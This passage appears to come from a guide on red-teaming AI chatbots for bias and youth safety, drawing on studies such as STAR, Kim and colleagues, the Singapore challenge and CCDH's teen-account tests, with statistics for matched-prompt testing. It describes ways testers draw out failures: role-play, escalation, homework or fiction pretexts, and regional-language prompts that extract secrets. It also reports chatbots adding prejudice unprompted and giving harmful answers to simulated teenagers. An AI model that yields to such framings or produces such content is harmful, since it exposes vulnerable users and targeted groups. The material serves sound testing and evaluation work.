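A company's own staff know the product and can start at once. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse the work or to speak publicly about what they find. Few have training in languages, history or law. The company may also rely unfairly on its minority employees to supply the missing perspectives.

Outside experts can fill some of these gaps. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting them to test GPT-4. Frontier Model Forum puts the number at 41, chosen for their earlier research or experience in areas that included fairness, law, education, healthcare and nuclear risks. They tested both early versions of the model and versions with some safeguards. Ofcom, which gives the number as 50, reports that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, apparently for about $100 an hour. Even if all 50 had worked 40 hours, the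 total would have been only $200,000. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies sometimes offer experts prestige or free use of the model instead of money.

Crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through online platforms, are cheaper and more numerous. Ofcom reports that Anthropic paid 324 of them $15 to $20 an hour for its early exercise and collected nearly 40,000 attacks in eight months. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each vulnerability they found in its image tools. The hackers worked from a list of about 100 descriptions of forbidden images. Such bounties work less well for bias, since a hacker would have to generate hundreds of outputs to earn one reward.

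Testers from the affected groups know things that other testers don't. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Employers and even prospective in-laws often look down on people from these universities. One participant was a private tutor who had heard that parents in a certain neighbourhood hired only graduates of prestigious universities. He had the model play a parent who interviews a tutor like him and then gossips about the tutor to a friend. A tester without his experience would be unlikely to think of this scenario. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative.

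The invented company could form its team from two employees, an employment lawyer for a few days, and several paid job applicants from the groups in its grid. The applicants should join early enough to help write the rules, because otherwise the company alone decides what counts as harm to them.

Microsoft, for example, now brings in outsiders through its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026. The company explains in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing requires. Through the alliance, Microsoft funds independent research at 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who will take part in its own tests.

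The gifts come with no required results, which protects the labs' independence, but they are small. A University of Washington lab that studies sociotechnical safety received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000. The specialists' network matters more for ethics red-teaming because its members will test Microsoft's systems directly. The announcement doesn't cover their pay or whether they can choose what to test.

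### Pay, consent and harm to testers

Testing can hurt the people who do it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, describe testers who reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers argue that testing differs from moderating harmful content that others have posted, because a tester has to think and write like an abuser to make the model respond. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect testers from distress. In one experiment the researchers cite, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real, and even when it communicated only by text.

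Kim and colleagues assessed their 20 testers' feelings before and after a 45-minute session. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. The testers' regard for their group fell, but their regard for themselves did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many felt empowered by helping to protect others like them.

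The study had no comparison group. The researchers took their second measurement straight after the session, so the study can't show how long the distress lasted. It may also understate the risk, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Testers could stop at any time with full pay. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and afterwards testers had a break, a debriefing and access to free counselling.

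The best data on longer exposure come from content moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied an international group of 166 moderators and a smaller American group. In both, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. These rates may not apply to testers, who mostly read text that a model has made up, while moderators see recordings of real violence. Moderators who thought their workplace cared less about their wellbeing were more depressed, though depression may also make a workplace look worse. This finding is more likely to apply to testers. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits on distressing material and a supportive team, and extend this advice to red-teaming.

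Testers' consent means little if they don't know what they will see. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task creators and three platform representatives. The workers wanted specific warnings and a real choice, but some task creators feared that detailed warnings would put people off. That fear is a poor reason to be vague, because the people a clear warning deters are the ones it should protect. Prolific, one of the platforms, lets task creators mark a study as sensitive and add keywords. A better system might let workers exclude a topic such as harassment and still accept other difficult tasks.

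Pendse and colleagues borrow further protections from other jobs. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Testers could similarly use a separate account for hostile roles and talk to colleagues afterwards. Managers can rotate assignments so nobody spends every day on the same kind of abuse. These ideas are plausible but still need trials with testers. Offering a therapist isn't enough. Gillespie and colleagues point out that organisers have taken unused therapists as a sign that an event was safe, when people may have stayed away because of stigma or fear for their jobs.

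Pay is easier to fix. Kim and colleagues paid testers $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Wages differ between countries, but this rate is close to what Anthropic paid untrained crowdworkers and far below the $100 OpenAI paid its experts. The invented company is asking rejected applicants to revisit some of their worst experiences because they know more about those experiences than its staff do, so it should pay them as experts.

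## Probing by human testers

A tester at the invented company is given a brief to get the assistant to stereotype an older applicant while she writes as an ordinary manager who needs a reference. She makes up a 61-year-old forklift driver with a spotless record and asks for the reference in plain words. The first version is fair. She then mentions that his new employer has just bought automated trucks, and the assistant adds that he is surprisingly open to new technology for his age. Nothing in his file supports "surprisingly". She asks for a shorter version to see whether the assistant keeps the phrase, and it does. She ends the conversation, rates it as a probable breach of the rule and writes down why.

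### From the brief to the rating

In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran sessions of this kind on a large scale. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. Each conversation had its own instructions, which software put together from up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- what the tester was pretending to use the chatbot for
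- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, a group to target

The researchers encouraged 10 to 15 turns but let testers stop when they liked. Conversations averaged 16.4 turns, with wide variation. After each conversation, the tester recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule, and which groups had come up.

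Kim and colleagues gave 20 testers 20 minutes of training, then had them probe chatbots for prejudice against graduates of universities outside Seoul. Each tester worked with the chatbot on the left of the screen and a record on the right. The record contained the rating, the reason for it, the kind of stereotype and the whole conversation, with a mark on the passage that decided the rating. The mark takes seconds to add and lets a second reader find the passage without searching through 20 turns.

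Most of these testers failed to get harmful responses at first, but improved quickly after their first success. Because they averaged only about four attempts each, much of what the study measured was people learning. The invented company should let its testers practise for a morning before it counts their results.

A tester's own rating of a response can only be a first filter. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a large exercise that the agency ran in late 2024. In-person participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. For online participants, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104, or 61%. Participants earned points for successes, which gave them a reason to flag doubtful cases, but even without that incentive, testers are hoping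 to find failures, and this can bias their ratings.

Annotating test conversations takes about as long as conducting them. Weidinger and colleagues spent 1,614 hours on the conversations, just under 12 minutes each, and 1,622 hours on annotation. At that rate, the invented company would need about 370 hours to annotate the 1,920 dialogues in its reduced plan, on top of 350 hours of testing, but its team has only 400 hours in total. The team will have to run fewer dialogues, or have annotators check everything the testers flag and only a sample of the rest.

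### Ways of drawing out a failure

Kim and colleagues sorted their testers' 82 attempts by approach. Some attempts combined several approaches, so the rows below add up to more than 82.

| What the tester does | Attempts | Tester rated the result harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the chatbot a prejudiced character to play | 37 | 26 |
| States a prejudice as if it were true and invites agreement | 25 | 17 |
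| Asks for a neutral report of what people think of the group | 16 | 7 |
| Sets up a scene in which people discriminate | 11 | 9 |
| Asks for stronger language as the conversation goes on | 9 | 9 |
| Gives a respectable reason for a request the chatbot would refuse | 6 | 6 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence of how well an approach works. An approach that worked only 61% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all six attempts. Escalation also has a built-in advantage, because a tester is most likely to ask for stronger language when the chatbot has already started to go along.

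Role-play was the most popular approach, and its results are the hardest to interpret. When a chatbot plays a sneering interviewer on request, people disagree about whether it has failed, because it did what the user asked. Annotators in Weidinger and colleagues' study disagreed about this too when the chatbot wrote fiction containing stereotypes. It's more worrying when the chatbot adds prejudice of its own. Kim and colleagues counted 17 responses that added biases the tester hadn't supplied and 11 that offered to make the text more discriminatory. In the private tutor scenario, the tester asked for a parent's discriminatory gossip, and the chatbot made up the details that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence.

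Stating a prejudice as fact is the approach closest to what a real manager might do unintentionally. He might say that new mothers always miss deadlines, then ask for feedback on an applicant who has just had a baby. The assistant can fail without writing anything rude if it bases its feedback on that remark.

A tester can also play someone who isn't attacking the assistant. To test how it treats a job applicant who has had forty rejections, she writes what such a person might write, lets the despair show gradually and never asks for anything forbidden. She checks whether the assistant misses signs of distress, for example by continuing to polish his CV after he has hinted at suicide. This takes some discipline, because a tester who steers the conversation towards a failure is no longer imitating an ordinary user.

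### Free exploration and assigned instructions

Testers who choose their own targets tend to test what they know or what is easy to exploit. Weidinger and colleagues compared their own conversations with those from two exercises that gave testers more freedom, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study and the three-day DEF CON event in August 2023. They also included conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each collection, converted each conversation into a list of numbers so that similar texts had similar numbers, and used a program to sort them into 20 clusters.

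Three of the clusters were about racism, gender bias or hatred of particular groups. By the researchers' counts, they contained 51% of the STAR conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. Many DEF CON volunteers asked about the model's training and got a refusal, or tried to extract passwords and personal details, including those of celebrities. The 2023 models are long out of date, but an organiser of a public contest today should still expect people to look for failures that are easy to demonstrate.

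The 51% is partly circular because the instructions in STAR named those topics. The more useful result is that testers who chose their own topics did not cover a wider range of subjects than testers who were given instructions, as far as the researchers could tell by looking at a map of the conversations.

All three exercises missed most of what bothered real users. About 30% of the flagged conversations were requests for advice or recommendations, compared with 1% of the conversations in STAR. Only 6% of the flagged conversations fell into the three clusters about bias, but this doesn't show that bias is rare, since users seldom notice it in a single answer. These figures are a good reason for the invented company to read its users' complaints before it writes any briefs.

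Assigned instructions have another advantage if software randomly picks the group, use and level of effort in each one. Suppose testers who choose freely get more failures about older applicants than about disabled ones. The assistant may treat older applicants worse, or the testers who chose to ask about them may have been more skilled or pushed harder. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between testers. It also lets the team compare groups, uses and levels of effort from the same set of conversations.

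Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters because people can't keep many more in mind. They warn that specialists may find it hard to use their expertise within such tight instructions, and suggest treating the instructions as a starting point in those cases. A lawyer who has spent years on disability discrimination shouldn't spend her few days at the company testing combinations picked by a program. The company could let her choose what to test and assign most of the grid to its other testers.

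### Who attacks and who judges

Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their ratings. If the conversation targeted a group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. Fact-checkers and medical professionals rated conversations in their own fields. When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and explanation, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

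These arbitrators usually weighed the two arguments, and their reasons often showed which word in the rule had caused the disagreement, such as "promotes" when the question was whether describing a stereotype promotes it. But "probably broke" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart, so two annotators could give opposite answers without triggering arbitration.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

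α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement they observed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Their alpha was 0.50, so annotators disagreed half as much as they would have by chance. Some of this came from unclear instructions and some from real differences of opinion.

To test whether group membership affects annotators' judgments, the researchers also gave some of these conversations to annotators outside the targeted group. For hate speech, in-group annotators judged the rule definitely or probably broken in 50% of cases and out-group annotators in 41%, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

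For the two rules combined, the paper's text gives 45% for in-group annotators and 30% for out-group annotators, but its table gives 39% for the out-group. The table is more believable because an appendix has almost the same figures, so the gap is about six points rather than 15. Even 39% is slightly odd, because it's lower than the 41% for each rule on its own.

In-group annotators objected more often than out-group annotators when the chatbot alluded to the group indirectly or praised it with a stereotype. Out-group annotators were more inclined to accept a response that contained a disclaimer. They also seemed quicker to object when the chatbot left a user's prejudice unchallenged. That last pattern may not be general, because the testers in Kim and colleagues' study all belonged to the targeted group and often called a chatbot complicit for this reason.

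Group membership made less difference to the success of attacks. Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to its own members and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, and the difference was not significant. Members and outsiders may still have found different failures, since an insider may uncover a stereotype that outsiders have never heard of. But if the invented company can get only a few hours from older or disabled applicants, the evidence favours having them judge conversations rather than attack the chatbot.

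### Race and gender together

The random instructions also allowed Weidinger and colleagues to ask whether the chatbot treated combinations of race and gender differently from what each would predict alone. In outline, the calculation looks like this:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + r + g + d

Here q is the chance that the chatbot breaks the rule, a is a baseline, r depends only on the targeted group's race, g depends only on its gender, and d depends on the combination of the two. The researchers fitted the equation with and without d to check whether it described the results better with d included.

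Suppose a chatbot breaks the rule in 20% of conversations about white men, white women and Black men. Based on race and gender alone, the predicted rate for Black women would also be 20%. If the true rate is 35%, d accounts for the difference, with a value of about 0.77.

In the real data, including d improved the fit significantly for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016), although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Further exploratory tests found the problem for some groups of non-white women but not for others.

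The result supports the earlier suggestion that the invented company spend some of its limited hours on a few combinations, such as older women. But the company can't use the study to choose which combinations to test, because all the participants lived in the United States, the conversations were in English, and the chatbot was a single model from early 2024.

### Nine countries and their own stereotypes

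Stereotypes also differ between countries, and a team in California is unlikely to know the ones about each Indonesian province. In November 2024, IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries for the Singapore challenge. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Before the challenge, the specialists from each country agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most there. The Indian specialists added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean specialists added physical appearance.

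The participants tested four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean programme developed for South-East Asian languages. Each country's team got three of them under code names. Everyone worked in both English and a regional language, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users who meant no harm.

Questions that invited a flattering stereotype worked particularly well. Models that might have been careful about naming China's poorest city were willing to name its richest, and to say which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Of the successful attempts, 86.1% needed only one prompt. That figure partly reflects the scoring, which the organisers designed to encourage short prompts that they could later turn into a benchmark.

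Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' command of each language also affected the results. These shares don't show how often the models failed per attempt. If participants made 2.3 times as many attempts in regional languages as in English, the failure rates could have been the same. To compare the rates, the organisers would also have to count unsuccessful attempts.

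The same caution applies to the kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | Share of successful attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Gender | 26.1% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 22.8% |
| Geography or national identity | 22.6% |
| Socio-economic status | 19.0% |
| Other | 9.5% |

Gender may rank first because the models handled it worst, or because five of the nine countries had made it a priority and so tested it more. The challenge showed that specialists could get hundreds of biased answers from these models in half a day without attacking them. It also produced a list of stereotypes that testers elsewhere would not have thought of.

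The next edition moved away from bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. An attempt succeeded if the participant obtained the app's secret "flag". This avoids arguments over what counts as biased, but makes the exercise closer to security testing.

Language still mattered. In the organisers' example, one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract an app's secret in English, while one simple question in Khmer was enough. A single case can't show how common this is, and the same app sometimes revealed its secret and sometimes didn't in response to an identical prompt. IMDA plans to publish the full results later in 2026.

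### Testers who are targets of the stereotype

Kim and colleagues went further than matching annotators to groups and asked people to try to get a chatbot to express prejudice against them. The testers each chose a chatbot they knew, mostly ChatGPT, and could use a card of general approaches. They drew on what had happened to them or what they feared might happen. Several were guided by their own discomfort and pressed further when a response made them feel the way a remark had in real life.

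The testers were good at noticing subtle prejudice. The most common harmful behaviour they recorded, in 35 responses, was that the chatbot assumed graduates of regional universities were inferior. In another 27, it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some of these responses advised the graduate to overcome the disadvantage through personal effort, which an outsider might well have read as encouragement.

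The study included no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that insiders find more. Most of the testers also attacked only one product, and they rated their own results. The study does describe closely what the work is like for the testers.

Testers often found success painful. Several took the chatbot's insults as the hidden opinion of society, because they knew it had learned from a vast amount of human writing. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". After the session, the testers expected more prejudice from others than they had before. One tester who never got a response he counted as a success felt ashamed of having kept trying to make a machine agree that he was inferior. Others felt guilty about using friends' experiences or writing in the voice of a bigot.

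Many testers also benefited from taking part. Educational prejudice is a sensitive subject in South Korea, and some were glad to discuss it openly. Testers who had relied on chatbots every day were surprised by how easily the chatbots could be steered, and said they would trust them less. This wariness may be the most lasting benefit, although the researchers asked about it only on the day of the testing.

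Kim and colleagues suggest that testers be credited for eliciting good responses as well as bad ones. Testers could then count a conversation in which the chatbot defended them as a success, and the developer would get examples of what the affected group considers a good answer. The researchers also want testers to learn beforehand that a chatbot's fluent insult does not represent society's view of them. The invented company could do both at almost no cost, but neither measure has been tested, so the company should still monitor how its testers are coping.

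### Adults posing as teenagers

Some people, such as a suicidal 13-year-old, are too vulnerable to test a chatbot themselves, so adults play their part. The Youth AI Safety Institute explains in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that its researchers play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to a teenager, with the product's protections switched on, and they often repeat a prompt because the answers vary. The institute belongs to the American nonprofit Common Sense Media and takes money from some of the companies it evaluates, but says that it alone decides what to publish.

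On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users aged 13 to 17. After the launch, the institute repeated the tests it had run on ChatGPT earlier that summer, using the same kinds of accounts and the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health cases that called for it. The institute's minimum for recognising a clear crisis is 95%.

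Some protections did worse after the launch than before. Repeating the same prompts makes this comparison much fairer than comparing two unrelated tests. It still can't prove that the new features caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in the same weeks.

The Youth AI Safety Institute also checked whether ChatGPT alerts a parent when a teenager seems to be in danger. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, even when testers openly discussed suicide. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that they depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager has just said. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

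A second test in October makes that explanation less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), registered four accounts to 13-year-olds in different countries and linked each one to a parent. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that researchers left the accounts alone for at least a day and then used each to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide or self-harm. The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents never got one. Since none of the four accounts had weeks of sensitive history, either something else can trigger an alert or OpenAI had changed the system since the institute's test.

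CCDH judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), one of the responses was a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions that had drawn a safe answer, often calling the request homework or fiction. Of those, another 49 produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%.

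The 41% figure applies to a teenager who asks a dangerous question once, and the 82% figure to one who keeps asking. Neither measures the share of ordinary teenagers' conversations that go wrong, since most teenagers don't ask these questions. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

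The 41% does not clearly show progress since the group's earlier test. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of 1,200 responses in that test were harmful. The 41% comes from 120 answers, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, or more if the four accounts tended to fail on the same questions. The earlier test also used a version of ChatGPT without effective parental controls. A fair comparison would need the same questions and the same kind of account, as in the institute's test.

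Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published the results of testing ten chatbots with accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks.

An adult may also imitate a teenager poorly. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, who runs the institute's assessments, concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". The researcher may use the wrong slang, or reveal in ten minutes what a real teenager would reveal over a month. Torney still prefers test accounts to the cheaper method of sending prompts directly to the underlying model, because direct prompts bypass age settings, crisis messages and parental controls. But using test accounts is slower.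 An assessment can take weeks, and the company may have changed the product by the time the results are published.

Companies also test each other's models this way. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises a WIRED investigation. Hundreds of Meta contractors opened accounts as under-18s, sent prompts about suicide, drugs and sex to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Meta calls this routine safety work, but its rivals didn't know about the tests and could fix the failures only if someone told them what the contractors had found.

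## Testing for bias with matched prompts

Suppose a tester gets the assistant to mock an applicant's Pakistani surname. She has found a breach of the safety policy, but she hasn't shown unequal treatment, because the assistant might mock any surname if pushed the same way.

A bias can also show up only across many replies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. GPT-4o mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries that averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The difference could go either way on an individual résumé, so one estimate, or even one pair, would not have revealed the bias.

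Asking another model to check each reply doesn't solve this. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025), 12 models judged biased answers to questions about people. They missed more bias when the question was neutral or kind ("who was giving the other the opportunity to learn how to use the phone?") than when it was negative. Biased job references are likely to be neutral or kind too, since few references are openly insulting.

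### How a matched test works

The tester chooses a decision she can record the same way every time, such as whether a reference recommends the applicant without reservation. She makes two copies of an applicant's file that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group. She sends both to the model with the same settings, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't affect the other. Then she repeats this with hundreds of files and compares the decisions pair by pair.

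The method comes from economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts that résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Language models are easier to test than employers, who would become suspicious if they received the same résumé twice under different names.

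The tester should use many names for each group because any one name has its own associations. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

### What the cue brings with it

The tester can signal a group by stating it, by using a name or by writing in a dialect. Stating it is the clearest signal, but people rarely mention their race when making a request, and doing so may trigger behavior the model learned in safety training. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the prompt said that the user was a Black man. When the request was written in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers had a more negative tone.

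Names are natural in a job application, but they also suggest social class, education and citizenship, and a model may not connect them with a group at all. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99% of prompts that said so directly, but in only 9% to 36% of prompts with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. If a test with names finds no gap, the model may be treating the groups alike or may not have connected the names with the groups.

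Changing the dialect alters a prompt more than changing any other cue, because the tester has to rewrite the request with different vocabulary, grammar and formality. OLMo2, one of the models in Tonneau and colleagues' study, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other models' advice did. It was apparently reacting to the wording. An applicant who writes in that dialect gets different advice whatever the reason, but the tester can't conclude that the model reacted to race.

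Testers can also add differences by accident. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest.

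The choice of cue can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues to race gave clearly opposite results. The result from a single cue would have differed from the majority result about a third of the time for race and almost a quarter of the time for gender.

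Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users give and reporting the results for each one separately. The invented company could use names to test references, because a manager always supplies a name. Applicants write their own questions to the assistant, so for those questions the company should also test dialects and non-native English.

### Four hundred pairs

Suppose the company takes 400 applicant files and has the assistant write two references for each. Version A has a name common among white British people, and version B one common among British Pakistanis. The company counts how many references recommend the applicant without reservation.

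| | B recommended | B not recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A recommended** | 300 | 33 |
| **A not recommended** | 13 | 54 |

The assistant recommended version A in 300 + 33 = 333 cases (83.25%) and version B in 300 + 13 = 313 cases (78.25%), a gap of 5 percentage points. For every 20 applicants with a Pakistani name, the assistant recommends one fewer than it would if they had a white British name.

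The 354 pairs in which both versions had the same result cancel out, so the gap depends only on the 46 split pairs. Call the two kinds of split pair b = 33 and c = 13, and the total number of pairs n = 400. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one such test to another, is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(46 − 1) / 400 ≈ 0.0168

or 1.68 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. If the company repeated the test many times with new files, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap. The data therefore fit anything from a slight bias to a serious one.

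Could chance have produced the whole gap? Even if the name made no difference, random variation between runs would produce some split pairs. But each split would then be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss, so the company should expect about 23 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 46 = 400 / 46 ≈ 8.7

(The 400 here is 20 squared, and it matches the number of pairs only by coincidence.) If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven, giving a result of 8.7 or more, would turn up in about 0.3% of such tests, so p is about 0.003. This p-value is not the probability that the assistant is fair.

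Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because comparing each file with itself removes the differences between applicants' records, which cause much of the variation in references. If the company had treated the references as coming from two unrelated sets of 400 applicants, p would have been about 0.07, and the company might have dismissed the gap as chance.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the company had run 40 files ten times each, a single unusual file could have produced ten of the split pairs. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs.

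A test this size can also miss a bias. If the true gap were 2 points and the number of split pairs stayed about the same, a test with 400 pairs would show no significant difference nearly four times out of five. Halving the standard error requires four times as many pairs.

### The danger of testing many groups

The company has 12 groups in its grid. If it compares each with a reference group and treats any p below 0.05 as evidence of bias, a perfectly fair assistant has a 5% chance of failing each test. Its chance of failing at least one, if the tests are independent, is

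1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 12 tests the threshold becomes 0.0042, and the result for Pakistani names is still statistically significant. If the company tests each of the assistant's four uses separately, it runs 48 tests, the threshold drops to about 0.001, and the result is no longer significant.

The choice of formula can change the result in a close case. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of McNemar's test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 19² / 46 ≈ 7.8 and a p-value of about 0.005, slightly above the threshold for 12 tests. The company should therefore choose the groups, the decision and the formula before it sees any results, and repeat any surprising finding with new files.

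Bonferroni also misses many real biases when the number of tests is large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. For m tests, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k / m. She finds the highest rank where the p-value is at or below this limit, then counts that result and every one ranked before it as findings.

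*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used this method for 2,964 tests of how names affect models' judgments of people. Without a correction, chance alone would have produced about 148 apparent biases. After the correction, there were 116 findings, only a few of which are likely to be false alarms.

### Generating the prompts automatically

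Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues automated this with a framework called CAFFE, described in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). They started from 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences in an older dataset and reduced each to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini then turned each of these into 12 pairs of prompts for each of four purposes, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation.

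The researchers sent a sample of 10,858 prompt pairs to three models that are now old. A model failed a pair if its two answers scored below 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the pairs, Mistral 7B 88% and Llama 2 7B 93%.

These figures are far too high to be rates of bias. A model will word its answers differently even when asked the same question twice, and Parziale and colleagues don't report how often that alone would cause a failure. With a different similarity measure, at most 6% of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed, and the researchers preferred the measure that found the most failures. Some answers should differ, because emotional sensitivity may affect gay and straight men's lives in different ways. The researchers acknowledge that different answers can be appropriate and leave the final judgment to a human tester.

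*SCOPE* (2026), by Parziale, Voria and colleagues, is a larger collection of prompts made in much the same way, with 120,640 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, disability and physical appearance. The researchers tried ten of the pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash to demonstrate the dataset and found differences in emphasis, but ten pairs are too few to show a pattern. Many of the prompts ask about groups in general, such as how ease of employment affects women. The invented company could borrow the topics, but it would have to write its own prompts because it needs to know how the assistant treats one woman with a particular CV.

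Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepBias*, test models that can interpret images. They show a model a generated picture of a person and ask a question that can't be answered from the picture, such as whether a person stopped by police outside a supermarket has committed a crime. The model can choose yes, no or "cannot determine", and only the last is correct. Matched pictures differ in the person's age, race or gender, which the question never mentions, and are otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them.

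One language model writes the questions, and the researchers train it to write more questions like the ones that drew biased answers. Another model rewrites each question over three rounds, using the tested model's replies. In one example, a blunt question about whether a person has difficulty learning new technology became one about whether a volunteer at a class would expect this person to need more help than the others. On questions about age, three open models chose "cannot determine" in 90% to 94% of the original cases, but in only 41% to 51% after the rewriting.

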